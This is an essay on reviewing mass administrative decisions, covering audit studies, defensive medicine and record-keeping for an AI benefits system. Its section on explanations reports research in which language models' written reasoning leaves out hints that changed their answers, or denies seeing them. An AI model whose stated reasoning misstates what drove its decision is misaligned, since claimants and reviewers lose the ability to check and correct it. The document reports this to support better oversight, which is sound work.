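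In 1998 the Board set up a quality review programme to measure accuracy and reduce remands. It gave a random sample of its judges' draft decisions to a team of full-time lawyers. If a reviewer found a legal error, she wrote a memorandum so that the judge could correct the draft before the Board issued it. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) used data on nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016, when the Board selected between 5% and 10% of drafts for review.

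The extra check had no appreciable effect. Veterans appealed the decisions the team had checked about as often as the rest, and the court remanded both at about the same rate. The large number of cases makes this result precise, so the researchers are unlikely to have missed a worthwhile improvement.

The Board nevertheless told Congress for more than a decade that its decisions were between 91% and 95% accurate. Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019) explains that the reviewers counted errors in an extremely deferential way, which raised the accuracy rate. When veterans appealed decisions that the reviewers had found free of error, the court sent back nearly three-quarters of them.

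The accuracy rate could have been right despite that last figure, because veterans and their lawyers tend to appeal the decisions with the most obvious faults. If veterans appeal eight of every 100 decisions that the reviewers passed, and the court returns six, the other 94 could all be correct. The random comparison and internal records are stronger evidence that the rate was wrong. They led Ho and colleagues to conclude that the programme was probably ineffective by design, because every error a reviewer reported would have lowered the accuracy rate that the Board wanted to keep high.

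One of the researchers, David Ames, had run the Board's quality review office. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, which he wrote with Handan-Nader and colleagues, argues that the Board used the programme to placate Congress with an appearance of accuracy. In *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, Ho and Marcus add that the programme gave the Board no incentive to improve. In 2017, about 100 of the Board's own lawyers sent congressional committees a statement of lost confidence, blaming higher production quotas, poor training and mismanagement.

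The experiment tested whether checking a draft improves it, not whether judges write better drafts because somebody may check them. The Board sampled drafts that judges had already written, so any extra care the judges took in anticipation of review would have improved checked and unchecked drafts equally. To measure this effect, the Board would have had to tell some judges in advance that reviewers would check more of their work. The high remand rate makes a large effect seem unlikely but does not rule out a small one.

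The Board has continued to check random samples. *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), testimony to Congress by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes monthly checks of draft decisions and monitoring of the cases that veterans take to court. But GAO reported that the Board had not fully assessed why its common errors occurred.

The benefits office could repeat the Board's mistake if it chose its own definition of a wrong decision and then reported its model's accuracy to ministers. For example, its reviewers might ask only whether a refusal was defensible, and nearly every refusal would pass that test.

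### Losing without learning

Courts see very few of the decisions that large offices make. *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication* reports that judges at the US Social Security Administration decided 629,337 disability claims in 2013, or more than two per judge each working day. Claimants took 18,779 decisions to federal court, about 3%. The share was about 0.03% for decisions by the office that hears Medicare appeals. *Judicial Review and Administrative Justice* (Arvind, Halliday and Stirton, 2021) points out that in Britain too, many people who feel wronged never challenge a decision, and most who do go somewhere other than a court.

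Federal judges see only refused claims, because the Social Security Administration cannot appeal when its own judge approves one. They may think a claim is strong because they have never seen the many stronger ones that the agency's judges approve. As a result, the agency receives detailed criticism for being too harsh but almost none for being too generous.

Many disputes also end before a judge explains what went wrong. In earlier research, housing and homelessness cases made up about a quarter of judicial review claims filed in England and Wales, but they made up only 2% of the judgments that Bondy and colleagues studied. Two of the same researchers had earlier found that 62% of homelessness claims settled before a judge decided whether the case could go ahead. A settlement may get the claimant a home within days, which is better for her than winning in court a year later, but it sets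 no precedent for later applicants.

Even the judgments are spread across many authorities. In the 20 months of the study, local authorities faced 109 final hearings, excluding cases with several defendants. These involved 69 authorities, and only 20 of them had more than one hearing. An authority that has lost only once cannot easily tell whether it made an isolated mistake or has a bad policy.

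Suppose the benefits office refuses 10,000 claims in a year, 1,000 of them wrongly because the model treated a gap in the claimant's medical records as a sign of good health. If 3% of refused claimants appeal, the tribunal receives 300 appeals, 30 of them about such gaps. The office settles 20 of these by paying the claimants and loses the other ten before ten different tribunal members, each of whom writes that the claimant was ill. The office pays those ten claimants too and records the rulings as ten separate errors of fact. The 970 wrongly refused claimants who did not appeal receive nothing.

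The overall figures hardly help. If the office settles or loses 20% of its other appeals, it settles or loses 84 of all 300, or 28%, which a manager could blame on a strict tribunal or on better lawyers. But if the office groups the cases by the reason the model gave, it finds that it settled or lost all 30 appeals against refusals based on a gap in the records. Examining every decision that the tribunal changes, as Services Australia promises to do, would catch the ten defeats but miss the 20 settlements.

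An office may also not want to learn from appeals. If each claim is worth £5,000, paying the 30 people who appeal costs £150,000, while correcting the rule costs £5 million. The office can avoid that larger bill by settling the strong appeals one by one, and to outsiders this looks the same as not knowing the rule is wrong. Robodebt, an automated debt-recovery scheme in Australia, continued for years after tribunal members began to reject its debts.

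Researchers have long doubted that judicial review makes agencies decide cases better. In 1978 a team led by the law professor Jerry Mashaw considered whether it improved disability decisions through precedent, steady feedback or the fear of reversal. They concluded that its benefits did not justify its costs. *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication* largely accepts those doubts but argues that courts can instead provide "problem-oriented oversight". A federal court that sees many appeals from the same agency may notice that one immigration judge is biased, or that a guidance document is distorting hundreds of refusals, and press the agency to deal with the cause. Courts now find such patterns unevenly, so the article also proposes that they collect simple data on appeals.

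In about 15% of the cases that claimants take to federal court, the Social Security Administration's lawyers ask the court to send the case back because they cannot defend the decision under the agency's own policy. Each request shows that the agency's internal appeal body missed a mistake. If the agency sorted these cases by cause, it could find a faulty instruction without waiting for a court to explain it.

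Lawyers who bring many similar cases can also reveal a pattern. Fourteen of the judgments in the English study concerned prisoners whom the Parole Board had refused an oral hearing, and the prisoners won eight. A barrister who had defended several of these cases expected prisons to allow more hearings as they saw how the courts were tending to rule, and in 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that the Board should normally hold them. This took years of repeated claims by people with specialist lawyers. Claimants refused by the benefits office would find it harder to bring such a series of cases, because each of them sees only one refusal letter and may not know that a gap in the records caused it.

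## What audits and malpractice suits do to real decisions

Court files show which decisions people challenged, but not what an office would have decided if nobody could have challenged it. A few researchers have been able to measure the effect of review because a lottery, a secret cut-off or a quirk of the law exposed some people to more of it than others in similar positions. They studied road builders, mayors, purchasing officers and doctors rather than software designers, but these people had money, careers or patients at stake, unlike most participants in the laboratory experiments.

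### Indonesian villages that knew the auditors were coming

In 2003, 608 villages in Java were about to surface dirt roads with sand, rocks and gravel, using government grants of typically about $8,800. Officials could steal by billing for materials that never arrived or for work that villagers had done unpaid. The government's audit agency normally checked about 4% of projects. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested whether a higher risk of audit would reduce theft. He chose 283 of the villages by lottery, and their officials learned before construction began that an audit was certain. The lottery selected whole subdistricts, because officials near an audited village might also have expected an audit.

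Olken measured the result with a team of engineers separate from the auditors. After construction, they dug ten holes in each road to measure the layers, then asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. He compared their estimate of the true cost with what the village had reported, and called the gap "missing expenditure." He also built four short test roads to find out how much sand and rock is lost without theft.

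In villages that expected an audit for certain, 19.2% of the road money was missing, compared with 27.7% in villages with the usual audit risk. This difference of 8.5 percentage points is borderline statistically significant (p = 0.058). Including the culverts and walls built with the roads gives a clearer difference of 9.1 points (p = 0.034), while one version of the analysis for roads alone gives only 4.8 points. Olken's summary figure is an average of about eight points.

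This effect came from expecting the audits. The engineers took their measurements before the final audits, and villages that auditors had already visited during construction did no better than villages still waiting for a visit. Compared with budgets fixed before anyone knew about the audits, officials seem to have put more materials and paid labour into the roads rather than reporting lower costs, although these separate estimates were not statistically significant.

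A fifth of the money was still missing when an audit was certain, partly because the auditors found little that could prove theft. They found fault in 90% of the villages, but mostly with procedure. Half the villages had not kept their expenditure ledger properly, and 38% had not followed the rules for choosing suppliers. Prosecutions of village officials were rare. Officials had more to fear from the public meeting at which the auditors read out their findings, and from the next election. Olken estimates that missing expenditure fell to about 6% in audited villages whose head faced re-election within two years.

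The auditors inspected the accounts and the road, but not who was hired. Relatives of the project's head were about 14 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road in audited villages than in unaudited ones, a large difference when only 30% of households had any. Workers with many social ties saw no similar increase, though the head might also trust them, which counts against the innocent explanation that he hired people he trusted in order to build a better road. Olken leans towards the view that nepotism substituted for theft, but does not claim to have proved it. The models of visible and invisible effort predict this kind of shift towards whatever the reviewer cannot see.

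Olken also tried making villagers the reviewers. In some villages, his team sent out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the road money. Attendance rose by about 40%, but total missing expenditure barely changed. Missing wages fell by 14 to 22 percentage points, while missing materials did not fall. Olken suspects that workers came to claim their own pay and left it to others to check the thickness of the road.

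### Brazilian towns chosen by lottery

Since 2003 Brazil's federal government has picked towns by public lottery and audited how they spent federal money. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, used these audits to test whether being audited reduces a town's later corruption. This is hard to measure because nobody knows how corrupt a town is until auditors look. But by 2015 the lottery had reached 1,949 towns, some more than once, so the researchers could compare towns being audited for the first time with towns in the same round that had been audited before. Because the lottery had decided which towns were in each group, the earlier audit should be the only systematic difference.

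Towns with an earlier audit had committed 7.9% fewer acts of corruption, such as awarding a contract to a firm that had not made the winning offer. Acts of mismanagement, such as badly completed forms or poorly stored medicines, did not measurably change. If officials had responded to audits with defensive documentation, their files would have been tidier and corruption would have stayed about the same.

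Avis and colleagues argue that a past audit made mayors think future audits were more likely, even though both groups faced the same chance of being drawn in the next lottery. Mayors could not know how many lotteries there would be, since the government held seven in some years and only one in another. The paper argues that mayors also learned from audits nearby. In towns with a local AM radio station, each additional audited neighbour was associated with a fall in corruption of about 7.5%. Towns without local media showed no such effect, so an audit that gets no publicity may change only the audited body.

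Audits also raised the likelihood of a later police operation or a mayor's conviction by about 20%, though from a low base. Avis and colleagues built a mathematical model of how mayors weigh stolen money against punishment and re-election. Using it, they attribute 72% of the fall in corruption to the fear of legal punishment. Unlike the 7.9% figure, that share depends on the model's assumptions.

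The Brazilian evidence has a weakness that the Indonesian evidence, which relied on holes dug in the road, does not. In Brazil the auditors produced the measure of corruption, so a mayor who had learned to hide theft would look like one who had stopped stealing. Avis and colleagues tested for this and found no evidence of it. The auditors also examined only federal money, so theft from a town's other funds would not appear in the figures.

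Researchers disagree about whether the audits left residents better off. *Effects of Anti-Corruption Audits on Early-Life Mortality* (Ramos, Nichter and colleagues, 2022) found that the audits improved survival early in life. Other work on audits of local governments in Brazil has concluded that they disrupted purchasing and harmed health services. Audits can reduce corruption without improving services if officials who fear making a mistake also buy less.

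### How a checklist discouraged auctions in Chile

Public bodies in Chile buy most goods and services through auctions or direct contracts. In an auction, the buyer publishes its criteria in advance and any qualified firm can bid. In a direct contract, the buyer picks a supplier, usually after getting a single quote, and has to give one of 21 permitted reasons, such as an emergency. Before 2011 the government had been pressing officials to hold more auctions. The Comptroller, the national audit agency, assumed that its audits would, if anything, also lead to more auctions.

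*Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2024) found that the audits pushed the other way. In 2011 and 2012 the Comptroller gave each public body a secret score for its importance and used cut-offs in the score to help decide which bodies to audit. A hospital just above a cut-off is much like one just below it, and neither knew the score existed. But the Comptroller was 16 to 19 percentage points more likely to audit bodies just above a cut-off than those just below. If the two groups then start to buy differently, the audits are the likely cause. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

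Just above the cut-off, the share of spending through auctions was 6.9 to 8.9 percentage points lower, and the share through direct contracts was 6.1 to 7.7 points higher. These figures measure the effect of crossing the cut-off, which led to audits of fewer than one in five additional bodies, so the effect of an actual audit must have been larger. Simple scaling suggests a shift of 34 to 49 points, but Gerardino and colleagues warn that the data are too weak to support a number that precise. More than half of the increase in direct contracts came from purchases that officials justified as emergencies, the excuse that is hardest to check afterwards.

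To find the reason, the researchers persuaded the Comptroller to audit 105 more contracts in 2015, using the same protocol but recording every check.

| | Auctions | Direct contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per contract | 51 | 19 |
| Infractions found per contract | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| Contracts with an infraction serious enough for a formal investigation | 24% | 12% |

The gap in checks between auctions and direct contracts hardly changed when Gerardino and colleagues controlled for contract size and product type. About 90% of the gap came from the supplier selection stage, where the two procedures differ, and little came from delivery, where they are much the same. An auction has published criteria, bids and scores, each of which an auditor can compare with a rule, while a direct contract leaves much less to compare.

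Suppose a purchasing officer gets 5% of steps wrong under any procedure. An auditor will find about one mistake on average in 19 checks of her direct contract, and between two and three in 51 checks of her auction. To look as good with auctions as with direct contracts, she would have to cut her error rate from 5% to below 2%. Switching to direct contracts is less work, so even an honest and careful officer has a reason to do it.

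The mistakes mattered to officers. Gerardino and colleagues surveyed 213 of them, 27% of those they approached. Fewer than a fifth thought dismissal, demotion or a criminal penalty was very likely after an infraction, but 66% expected a reprimand from a supervisor. 73% rated the consequences as at least as bad as losing 5% of their salary for a year.

Two other explanations fit the evidence less well. One is that officers relaxed because they expected no further audit for a while, but audited bodies were no less likely to be audited again the next year, and only about 4% of the officers surveyed thought they were. The other is that the audit took so much time that real emergencies piled up, but the median officer spent only five hours on it.

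The switch moved purchases away from auctions with more than three bidders and towards direct contracts with a single quote. Firms that had not sold to the same body before had won about 17% of contracts, and their chance of winning fell by 2.4 to 4.6 percentage points. Prices rose by 10% to 15%, but that estimate covers only goods with clear units, such as litres or kilograms, and only the products for which buyers had moved furthest from auctions. Direct contracts aren't always worse. Gerardino and colleagues cite research in which officials with more discretion got better value, particularly in capable governments, and Chile's is one. But the heavy use of the emergency excuse makes it hard to believe that buyers switched to get better value.

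By the second year the effect had shrunk by about half. Some of the bodies below the cut-off had been audited by then, and others had probably heard about the checks, since 80% of officers said they learned about audits from other public bodies. The gap between the groups could therefore have narrowed because more bodies had started avoiding auctions, which would be less comforting than if the effect had worn off.

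Gerardino and colleagues suggest that auditors could sample the same number of steps from each kind of purchase, or spend longer checking the reason for not holding an auction, which is the most important step in a direct contract. Auditors could also audit direct contracts more often or treat small slips in auctions more leniently. The Comptroller has since made audits of direct contracts more likely.

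### Doctors and the patients who cannot sue

Defensive medicine is treatment that doctors choose partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. It is hard to measure because nearly every patient can sue, which leaves few patients to compare them with. The US military provides such a group, because active-duty service members cannot sue over care from military doctors at a military hospital. Relatives treated at the same hospital can sue, as can anyone treated at a civilian one.

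*Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) used these rules to estimate what doctors do when a lawsuit is impossible. Military and civilian hospitals differ in other ways, so the paper used service members' relatives as a comparison group. Suppose relatives' care costs 10% less at military hospitals and service members' care costs 15% less. Since relatives can sue in both places, the 10% must come from the hospitals, which leaves about 5% for the inability to sue. The paper also tracked what happened when the military closed hospitals on its bases, which sent service members to civilian doctors whom they could sue.

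*Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of a study, reports that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital inpatients by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. Most of the difference was in diagnosis, with diagnostic testing 22% lower for patients who could not sue. The study covered nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013.

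Frakes and Gruber call the evidence "suggestive", and it has limits. Service members are healthier than most patients, and military doctors are more likely to earn a salary and so may gain less than other doctors from ordering tests. Harms that are rare or slow to appear might not show up in measures such as death and readmission. But a doctor who treats service members and their relatives on the same ward may follow the same habits with both, and the comparison would then understate how much lawsuits have changed medicine.

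The threat of a lawsuit can also lead doctors to do less. In *Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices* (2020), Frakes and Gruber applied the same method to childbirth, and also compared births by the same mother under different rules. Immunity led to more intensive treatment, again with no measurable harm. MIT News reported that doctors performed about 4% more caesareans when they could not be sued. Gruber's explanation was that doctors who worry about "errors of commission" may do less. A patient can blame a doctor for skipping a scan that would have found a disease, or for an operation that went wrong. The threat of a lawsuit seems to move doctors towards whichever choice is harder to blame them for, which depends on the kind of care.

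Similarly, staff at a benefits office have a reason to approve doubtful claims if they fear appeals, and to refuse them if they fear an auditor who looks only for overpayments.

Surveys of doctors can show how many ever practise defensive medicine, but they are a poor guide to how much difference it makes. *Medical Malpractice Stress Syndrome, Malpractice-Related Anxiety, and Defensive Medicine Practices*, a survey of emergency physicians in Turkey, cites an estimate that about three-quarters of physicians worldwide practise some form of it. That figure is much higher than 5%, but it counts any doctor who orders even one needless scan a year, which adds almost nothing to costs.

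### Managers who admit to choosing the second-best option

Spending records have the opposite limitation, since they contain nothing about what the doctor believed. To learn that, researchers have to ask.

For *C. Y. A*, Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018) surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration. They asked the managers how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had "a defensive component", meaning that the manager had put self-protection ahead of what was best for the organisation. The average was 2.5. Eighty per cent of managers reported at least one, and 17% said that at least half were defensive.

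Few of the examples the managers gave involved courts. One manager kept a senior colleague in the job to avoid a confrontation, and part of the service stalled for 16 months. Another hired an internal candidate under pressure from above, despite thinking an outsider would do better. Avoiding conflict with colleagues or staff accounted for 35% of the examples, and giving way to superiors for 19%. Most managers did not regard legal consequences as an important cause of such decisions.

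Managers reported more defensive decisions when their teams looked for a culprit after a failure. Artinger and colleagues measured each team's approach to failure with eight statements, including one about whether the team's first response to an error is to search for the person responsible. The correlation between a constructive approach and the number of defensive decisions was −0.31, a moderate link that accounts for about a tenth of the variation between managers. It remained after the researchers controlled for age, experience and job satisfaction.

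The link between the team and the decisions may not be causal. Each manager described both in one sitting, so an unhappy manager may have given gloomy answers to everything. A manager who often acts defensively may also create a team in which people hide their mistakes. Artinger and colleagues say it would take an experiment to settle the question.

The 2.5 figure is also uncertain. The survey invitation passed down six levels of management, and anyone who disliked the subject could decline to forward it. Artinger and colleagues believe that this, along with managers' embarrassment about admitting to defensive decisions, makes their figure too low. It could also be too high if managers who were bothered by defensive decisions were more willing to reply, or if managers counted decisions in which self-protection played only a small part. Managers also don't always judge their own motives well.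 Many blamed politicians for defensive decisions, yet those whose work politicians directly influenced reported no more of these decisions than the rest.

The survey is therefore better evidence that defensive decisions are common than that outside review causes them. The Chilean case suggests a possible link. Auditors rarely had officers punished, but their findings went to supervisors who could issue reprimands. Outside review may affect decisions, for good or bad, largely through how the office responds to it.

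### Whether people can choose what the auditor checks

The audits in Indonesia and Brazil improved conduct, while the audits in Chile distorted it, even though Chile had the most capable government and the least corruption of the three. The freedom to choose a less closely checked route helps explain the difference. The number of checks does not explain it, since auditors in Indonesia also used a long checklist.

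Indonesian villages had settled on a road, a design and a budget before they heard about the audits, so they could not switch to a project that was harder to inspect. Officials had to put more rock in the road to satisfy an auditor who would inspect it. Their behaviour seems to have got worse in hiring, where they still had a free choice that no auditor examined. Brazilian auditors chose the projects they inspected at random, so mayors could not easily tell where theft would be safe. Chilean officers, however, could choose between two procedures for much the same purchase, one of which had 32 fewer checks.

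The effect of an audit also depends on which faults count against people. In Brazil, a town's record of corruption predicted later legal action, but its record of mismanagement did not, so mayors had reason to steal less but little reason to perfect their paperwork. In Chile, an officer who held an open auction and made small mistakes could look worse than one who had avoided competition. Artinger and colleagues recommend rewarding people for a good process rather than a good outcome, because managers cannot control luck. But the Chilean results suggest that counting the steps someone got right is a poor way to measure process.

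An organisation that expects an audit of its AI decision system may, like the Chilean officers, be able to choose an option that gives the auditor less to check. Suppose the benefits office can build its own model or buy a finished product. An auditor can check 50 items on the office's model, including the training data, the test results, the reasons for each cut-off and the decision logs, but only 15 on the product, because the supplier doesn't disclose the rest. If staff make mistakes on 4% of items, the auditor will find an average of two faults with the office's own model and 0.6 with the product. The office looks better if it buys, even if the product wrongly refuses more people. It would look better still if it left the decisions to caseworkers who record no reasons, or if it called the system a temporary pilot and the audit did not cover pilots. Audits of hiring software carry the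 same risk if employers can decide whether the rules apply to them.

The Chilean fixes would apply here fairly directly. An auditor could run the same test on old claims for every option, including caseworkers working by hand. The auditor could also ask why the office chose a system that outsiders can barely examine, and record a supplier's refusal to disclose its test results as a fault in its own right. The product would then no longer get a cleaner report just because the auditor had less to check.

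## What an AI decision system must record so that others can review it

Auditors in Chile found more faults in auctions than in direct contracts because auctions left records of more steps. An AI decision system may record only its answer unless somebody designs it to record more. Before a benefits office processes any claims with such a system, it has therefore settled much of what a court or auditor can check later.

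In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) propose a framework called reviewability for choosing what to record. They base it on administrative law because courts there examine the process around a decision rather than the official's mind. They treat automated decision-making as a similar process that involves people as well as software, starts before the decision and continues after it. They argue that an explanation of the model often gives regulators too little information about this wider process.

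### From the contract to the complaint

The framework begins with commissioning, when the office decides what problem the system should solve, whether to automate at all and whom to buy from. Useful records from this stage include the system's stated purpose, the alternatives considered, the legal advice and any assessment of who might be harmed. A reviewer can use them to examine whether the office was entitled to use such a system and had good reasons for choosing it.

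To build a model, the office or its supplier collects and cleans data, chooses the inputs, and trains and tests the model. To judge whether the model suited its purpose, a reviewer needs to know where the data came from, what the builders removed, and how the model performed in tests. If the training data came from a period when caseworkers were unusually strict, the model will have learned their strictness, and a reviewer could discover this only from a record of the data's origin.

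In the third stage, the office records what went into the system for each decision, what came out, what staff did with the output and what happened to the claimant. These entries show why a particular claimant was refused, which is what claimants are most likely to ask.

The last stage is investigation, when someone audits the system or follows up a complaint. The office should record what the investigators found and what it changed as a result, so that a later reviewer can tell whether it acted on faults it knew about. For example, an office that settled 20 appeals about gaps in medical records without changing the model would have to explain why.

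Cobbe and colleagues want records, at every stage, of both what the designers planned and what actually happens. For example, a manual may require caseworkers to review every refusal, while timestamps show that they confirm one a minute. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, makes the same point about human oversight. Organisations tend to offer a reporting chart, but better evidence would name the reviewer, document that person's authority to intervene, and record what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

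Cobbe and colleagues also say that a useful record should be relevant to the kind of review people expect, accurate, proportionate, and comprehensible to whoever will read it. These criteria can conflict. For example, a complete technical log may be accurate but incomprehensible to a claimant. They propose this framework but do not test whether offices that keep such records make better decisions.

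### One refused claim

Suppose the benefits office has caseworkers confirm each refusal that its model recommends. The office refuses a claim from a 52-year-old woman with arthritis, and her appeal reaches the tribunal six months later. By then the office has retrained the model and the caseworker has left. The tribunal can still reconstruct the decision if the office kept a log like this one.

| Entry | What the log contains | What a reviewer can check |
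|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Age 52; arthritis; no hospital visits in the past year; medical data copied on 12 January | Whether the data match the claimant's evidence |
| Model version | 2.3, in use since 1 February | Whether the office had tested and approved this version |
| Thresholds | Refuse below 0.30, approve above 0.70 | Whether these are the cut-offs that managers authorised |
| Output | Score of 0.28, recommendation to refuse | Whether the same inputs produce the same score again |
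| Human action | Caseworker 17 opened the claim on 3 March at 11:05:10 and confirmed the refusal at 11:05:50, without opening any attachment | Whether a person considered the evidence |
| Reason given | "The medical evidence does not show a serious limitation" | Whether the reason fits the other entries |

The claimant has letters from six hospital visits in the year before 12 January, so the office's data were wrong. The tribunal asks the office to run version 2.3 again with six visits instead of none. The score rises to 0.46, which would have sent the claim to a caseworker for a full decision. The system therefore recommended refusal because the visits were missing from its data.

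The log also undermines the reason in the refusal letter. The caseworker spent 40 seconds on the claim and opened none of the medical evidence, so he had no basis for saying what it showed.

To repeat the calculation, the office has to keep version 2.3 itself as well as the log. If the system uses a language model, the office also needs the full prompt and the settings that control randomness, because the same prompt can produce different answers. A supplier that runs the model on its own servers may withdraw the old version before the appeal, so the office would have to secure access when it signs the contract.

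### Errors that no single log reveals

If the claimant really had not been to hospital, every entry in the log is correct, but the tribunal cannot tell from the log whether 0.28 was a reasonable score. To judge that, it needs results from many similar claims.

Imagine that an independent panel decides 400 old claims that scored between 0.25 and 0.30. It finds that 110 of the claimants (27.5%) qualified, which is what the scores predict. But 80 of the 400 lived in rural areas far from a hospital, and 48 of those (60%) qualified, compared with 62 (19%) of the other 320. The model treats a lack of hospital visits as a sign of good health, which is a poor guide for people who live two hours from a hospital, but a reviewer who read only one rural claimant's log would see nothing wrong with it.

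Accuracy tests can miss errors that a log would reveal. If a failed data transfer deleted the hospital visits of 12 claimants out of 10,000, the overall error rate would rise by at most 0.12 percentage points, which an ordinary accuracy test would not detect, but each of the 12 could find the mistake by reading their own log entry.

The right cut-off depends on how the office weighs wrong refusals against wrong approvals. A reviewer can't tell from either kind of record whether 0.30 is right, and has to look for the office's reasoning in the files from before the launch.

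### Explanations that leave out the cause

The office could have a language model write the reason in each refusal letter at almost no cost. If a separate model produced the score, the language model has the file and the score of 0.28 but not the calculation that connects them, so it can only write a plausible justification for refusal. The result is much like a post hoc rationalization, which US courts have refused to accept from agencies since *Chenery*.

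A language model that decides the claim itself can write out its reasoning before it answers, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. Even though this reasoning comes before the decision, it may not describe what produced it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) summarises experiments in which researchers cut the written reasoning short or inserted mistakes, and the model often gave the same answer. In those cases the answer did not depend on the removed or corrupted steps.

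Researchers also test explanations by planting hints. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint towards one answer, such as a remark that somebody favours B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports 41,832 runs of this kind, using 498 questions and 12 reasoning models that anyone can download or inspect. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs. Depending on the model, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases. An earlier team found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

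When the hint was someone's opinion, the reasoning acknowledged it 53.9% of the time on average. Similarly, a caseworker's note that a claimant "seemed fine on the phone" might sway a model without appearing in the refusal letter.

Young also found that words acknowledging the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the models' working but only about 28.6% of their final answers. Young suspects that the models suppress what they have recognised, but some of the gap may only reflect brevity, since a final answer is usually shorter than the working. Either way, an office that stores only the final answer discards the text more likely to mention the real cause.

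These percentages are rough. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Exam questions with planted hints also differ from a benefits file, and developers have since released stronger models. But model family and training method predicted the results better than model size did, so the office cannot assume that a larger model's explanations will be more accurate and would have to test the model it buys.

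The text can mislead a reviewer in other ways. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes models that claimed to see no hint in a question even though their answers followed one. *Opening the Black Box* (2026) discusses "silent error corrections", in which a model corrects a mistake internally but leaves it in the written steps. A tribunal that found such a mistake might overturn a decision that did not depend on it.

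Written reasoning is more reliable when the task is hard. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that the reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. A model that has to add up 30 years of contributions may need to write down the running totals. It can probably refuse a simple claim without writing out any steps, so the reasons it gives are less likely to reflect how it decided. The same paper cites work in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer.

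The US ban on post hoc rationalization depends on when an agency gave its reason. Timing is a weaker test for a language model, because a reason written before the answer can still leave out what caused the answer. But a reviewer can repeat a model's decision with one fact changed, which is impossible with an official. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more consistent, describes a test in which researchers change the factor that the written reasoning presented as decisive, then check whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. If the refusal letter gives a lack of hospital visits as the reason, the office can enter six visits and run the claim again. If the model still refuses the claim, the letter gave the wrong reason or left out another that was sufficient by itself.

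*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) goes further, suggesting that such monitoring, together with methods for examining a model's inner workings, could give people more assurance about AI decisions than they now have about human agencies. Offices would have to run the tests to provide that assurance. An office that expects a sceptical tribunal would learn more from rerunning a few hundred refused cases with changed facts than from having its model write longer letters.

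### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some of these records for systems it classes as high-risk. In *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the law firm Cuatrecasas lists access to essential services among the high-risk fields, which would normally include a system that decides disability claims.

The provider, meaning the organisation that develops the system or markets it under its own name, must prepare technical documentation. According to the AI Act Service Desk, a European Commission site, this includes the testing procedures, test data, measures of accuracy and any potentially discriminatory effects. The people responsible must also date and sign the test reports, which makes it harder to invent a favourable testing history once a lawsuit begins.

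The logging duty is less specific. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to automatically record events throughout its life that are relevant to spotting risks or substantial changes and to monitoring the system in use. The article lists specific entries only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. Those systems must record the input that led to a match and the people who verified it. The article does not list the score, the threshold or the caseworker's reason as entries for a benefits system. An office might therefore comply with a log that helps engineers monitor the software but does not let a tribunal reconstruct a refusal. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* goes further, arguing that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and versions are not enough to comply for high-risk work shared between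 people and AI, because they miss how people delegate to a system, oversee it and correct it, which is the source of many serious failures.

Providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* sets out the same duty for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Six months would be too short for an office that reclaims payments two years later, so whether it must keep its logs long enough depends largely on how regulators interpret "appropriate to the intended purpose".

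The Act also gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the explanation must cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not apply where other EU law already gives the same right, and AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, expects data protection law to take priority. The office would have to state that the model recommended refusal and a caseworker confirmed it. It could do so truthfully from its log, without having to trust a model's account of itself.

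The documentation and logging duties were due to apply to systems like this one from 2 August 2026. In July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed fields such as essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

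The right to an explanation, in Article 86, does not seem to have been delayed. Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces the amended timetable, which postpones only three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. On that wording, the right has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A claimant who asks for an explanation before then may first have to argue that the right already has effect.

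The postponement also gives suppliers a way to avoid the new duties, which do not apply to a system put on the market before the deadline unless its design later changes significantly. Suppliers therefore have a reason to launch early and put off major improvements. The Act as adopted in 2024 limited this by requiring systems intended for public bodies to comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

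### Prompts in the administrative record

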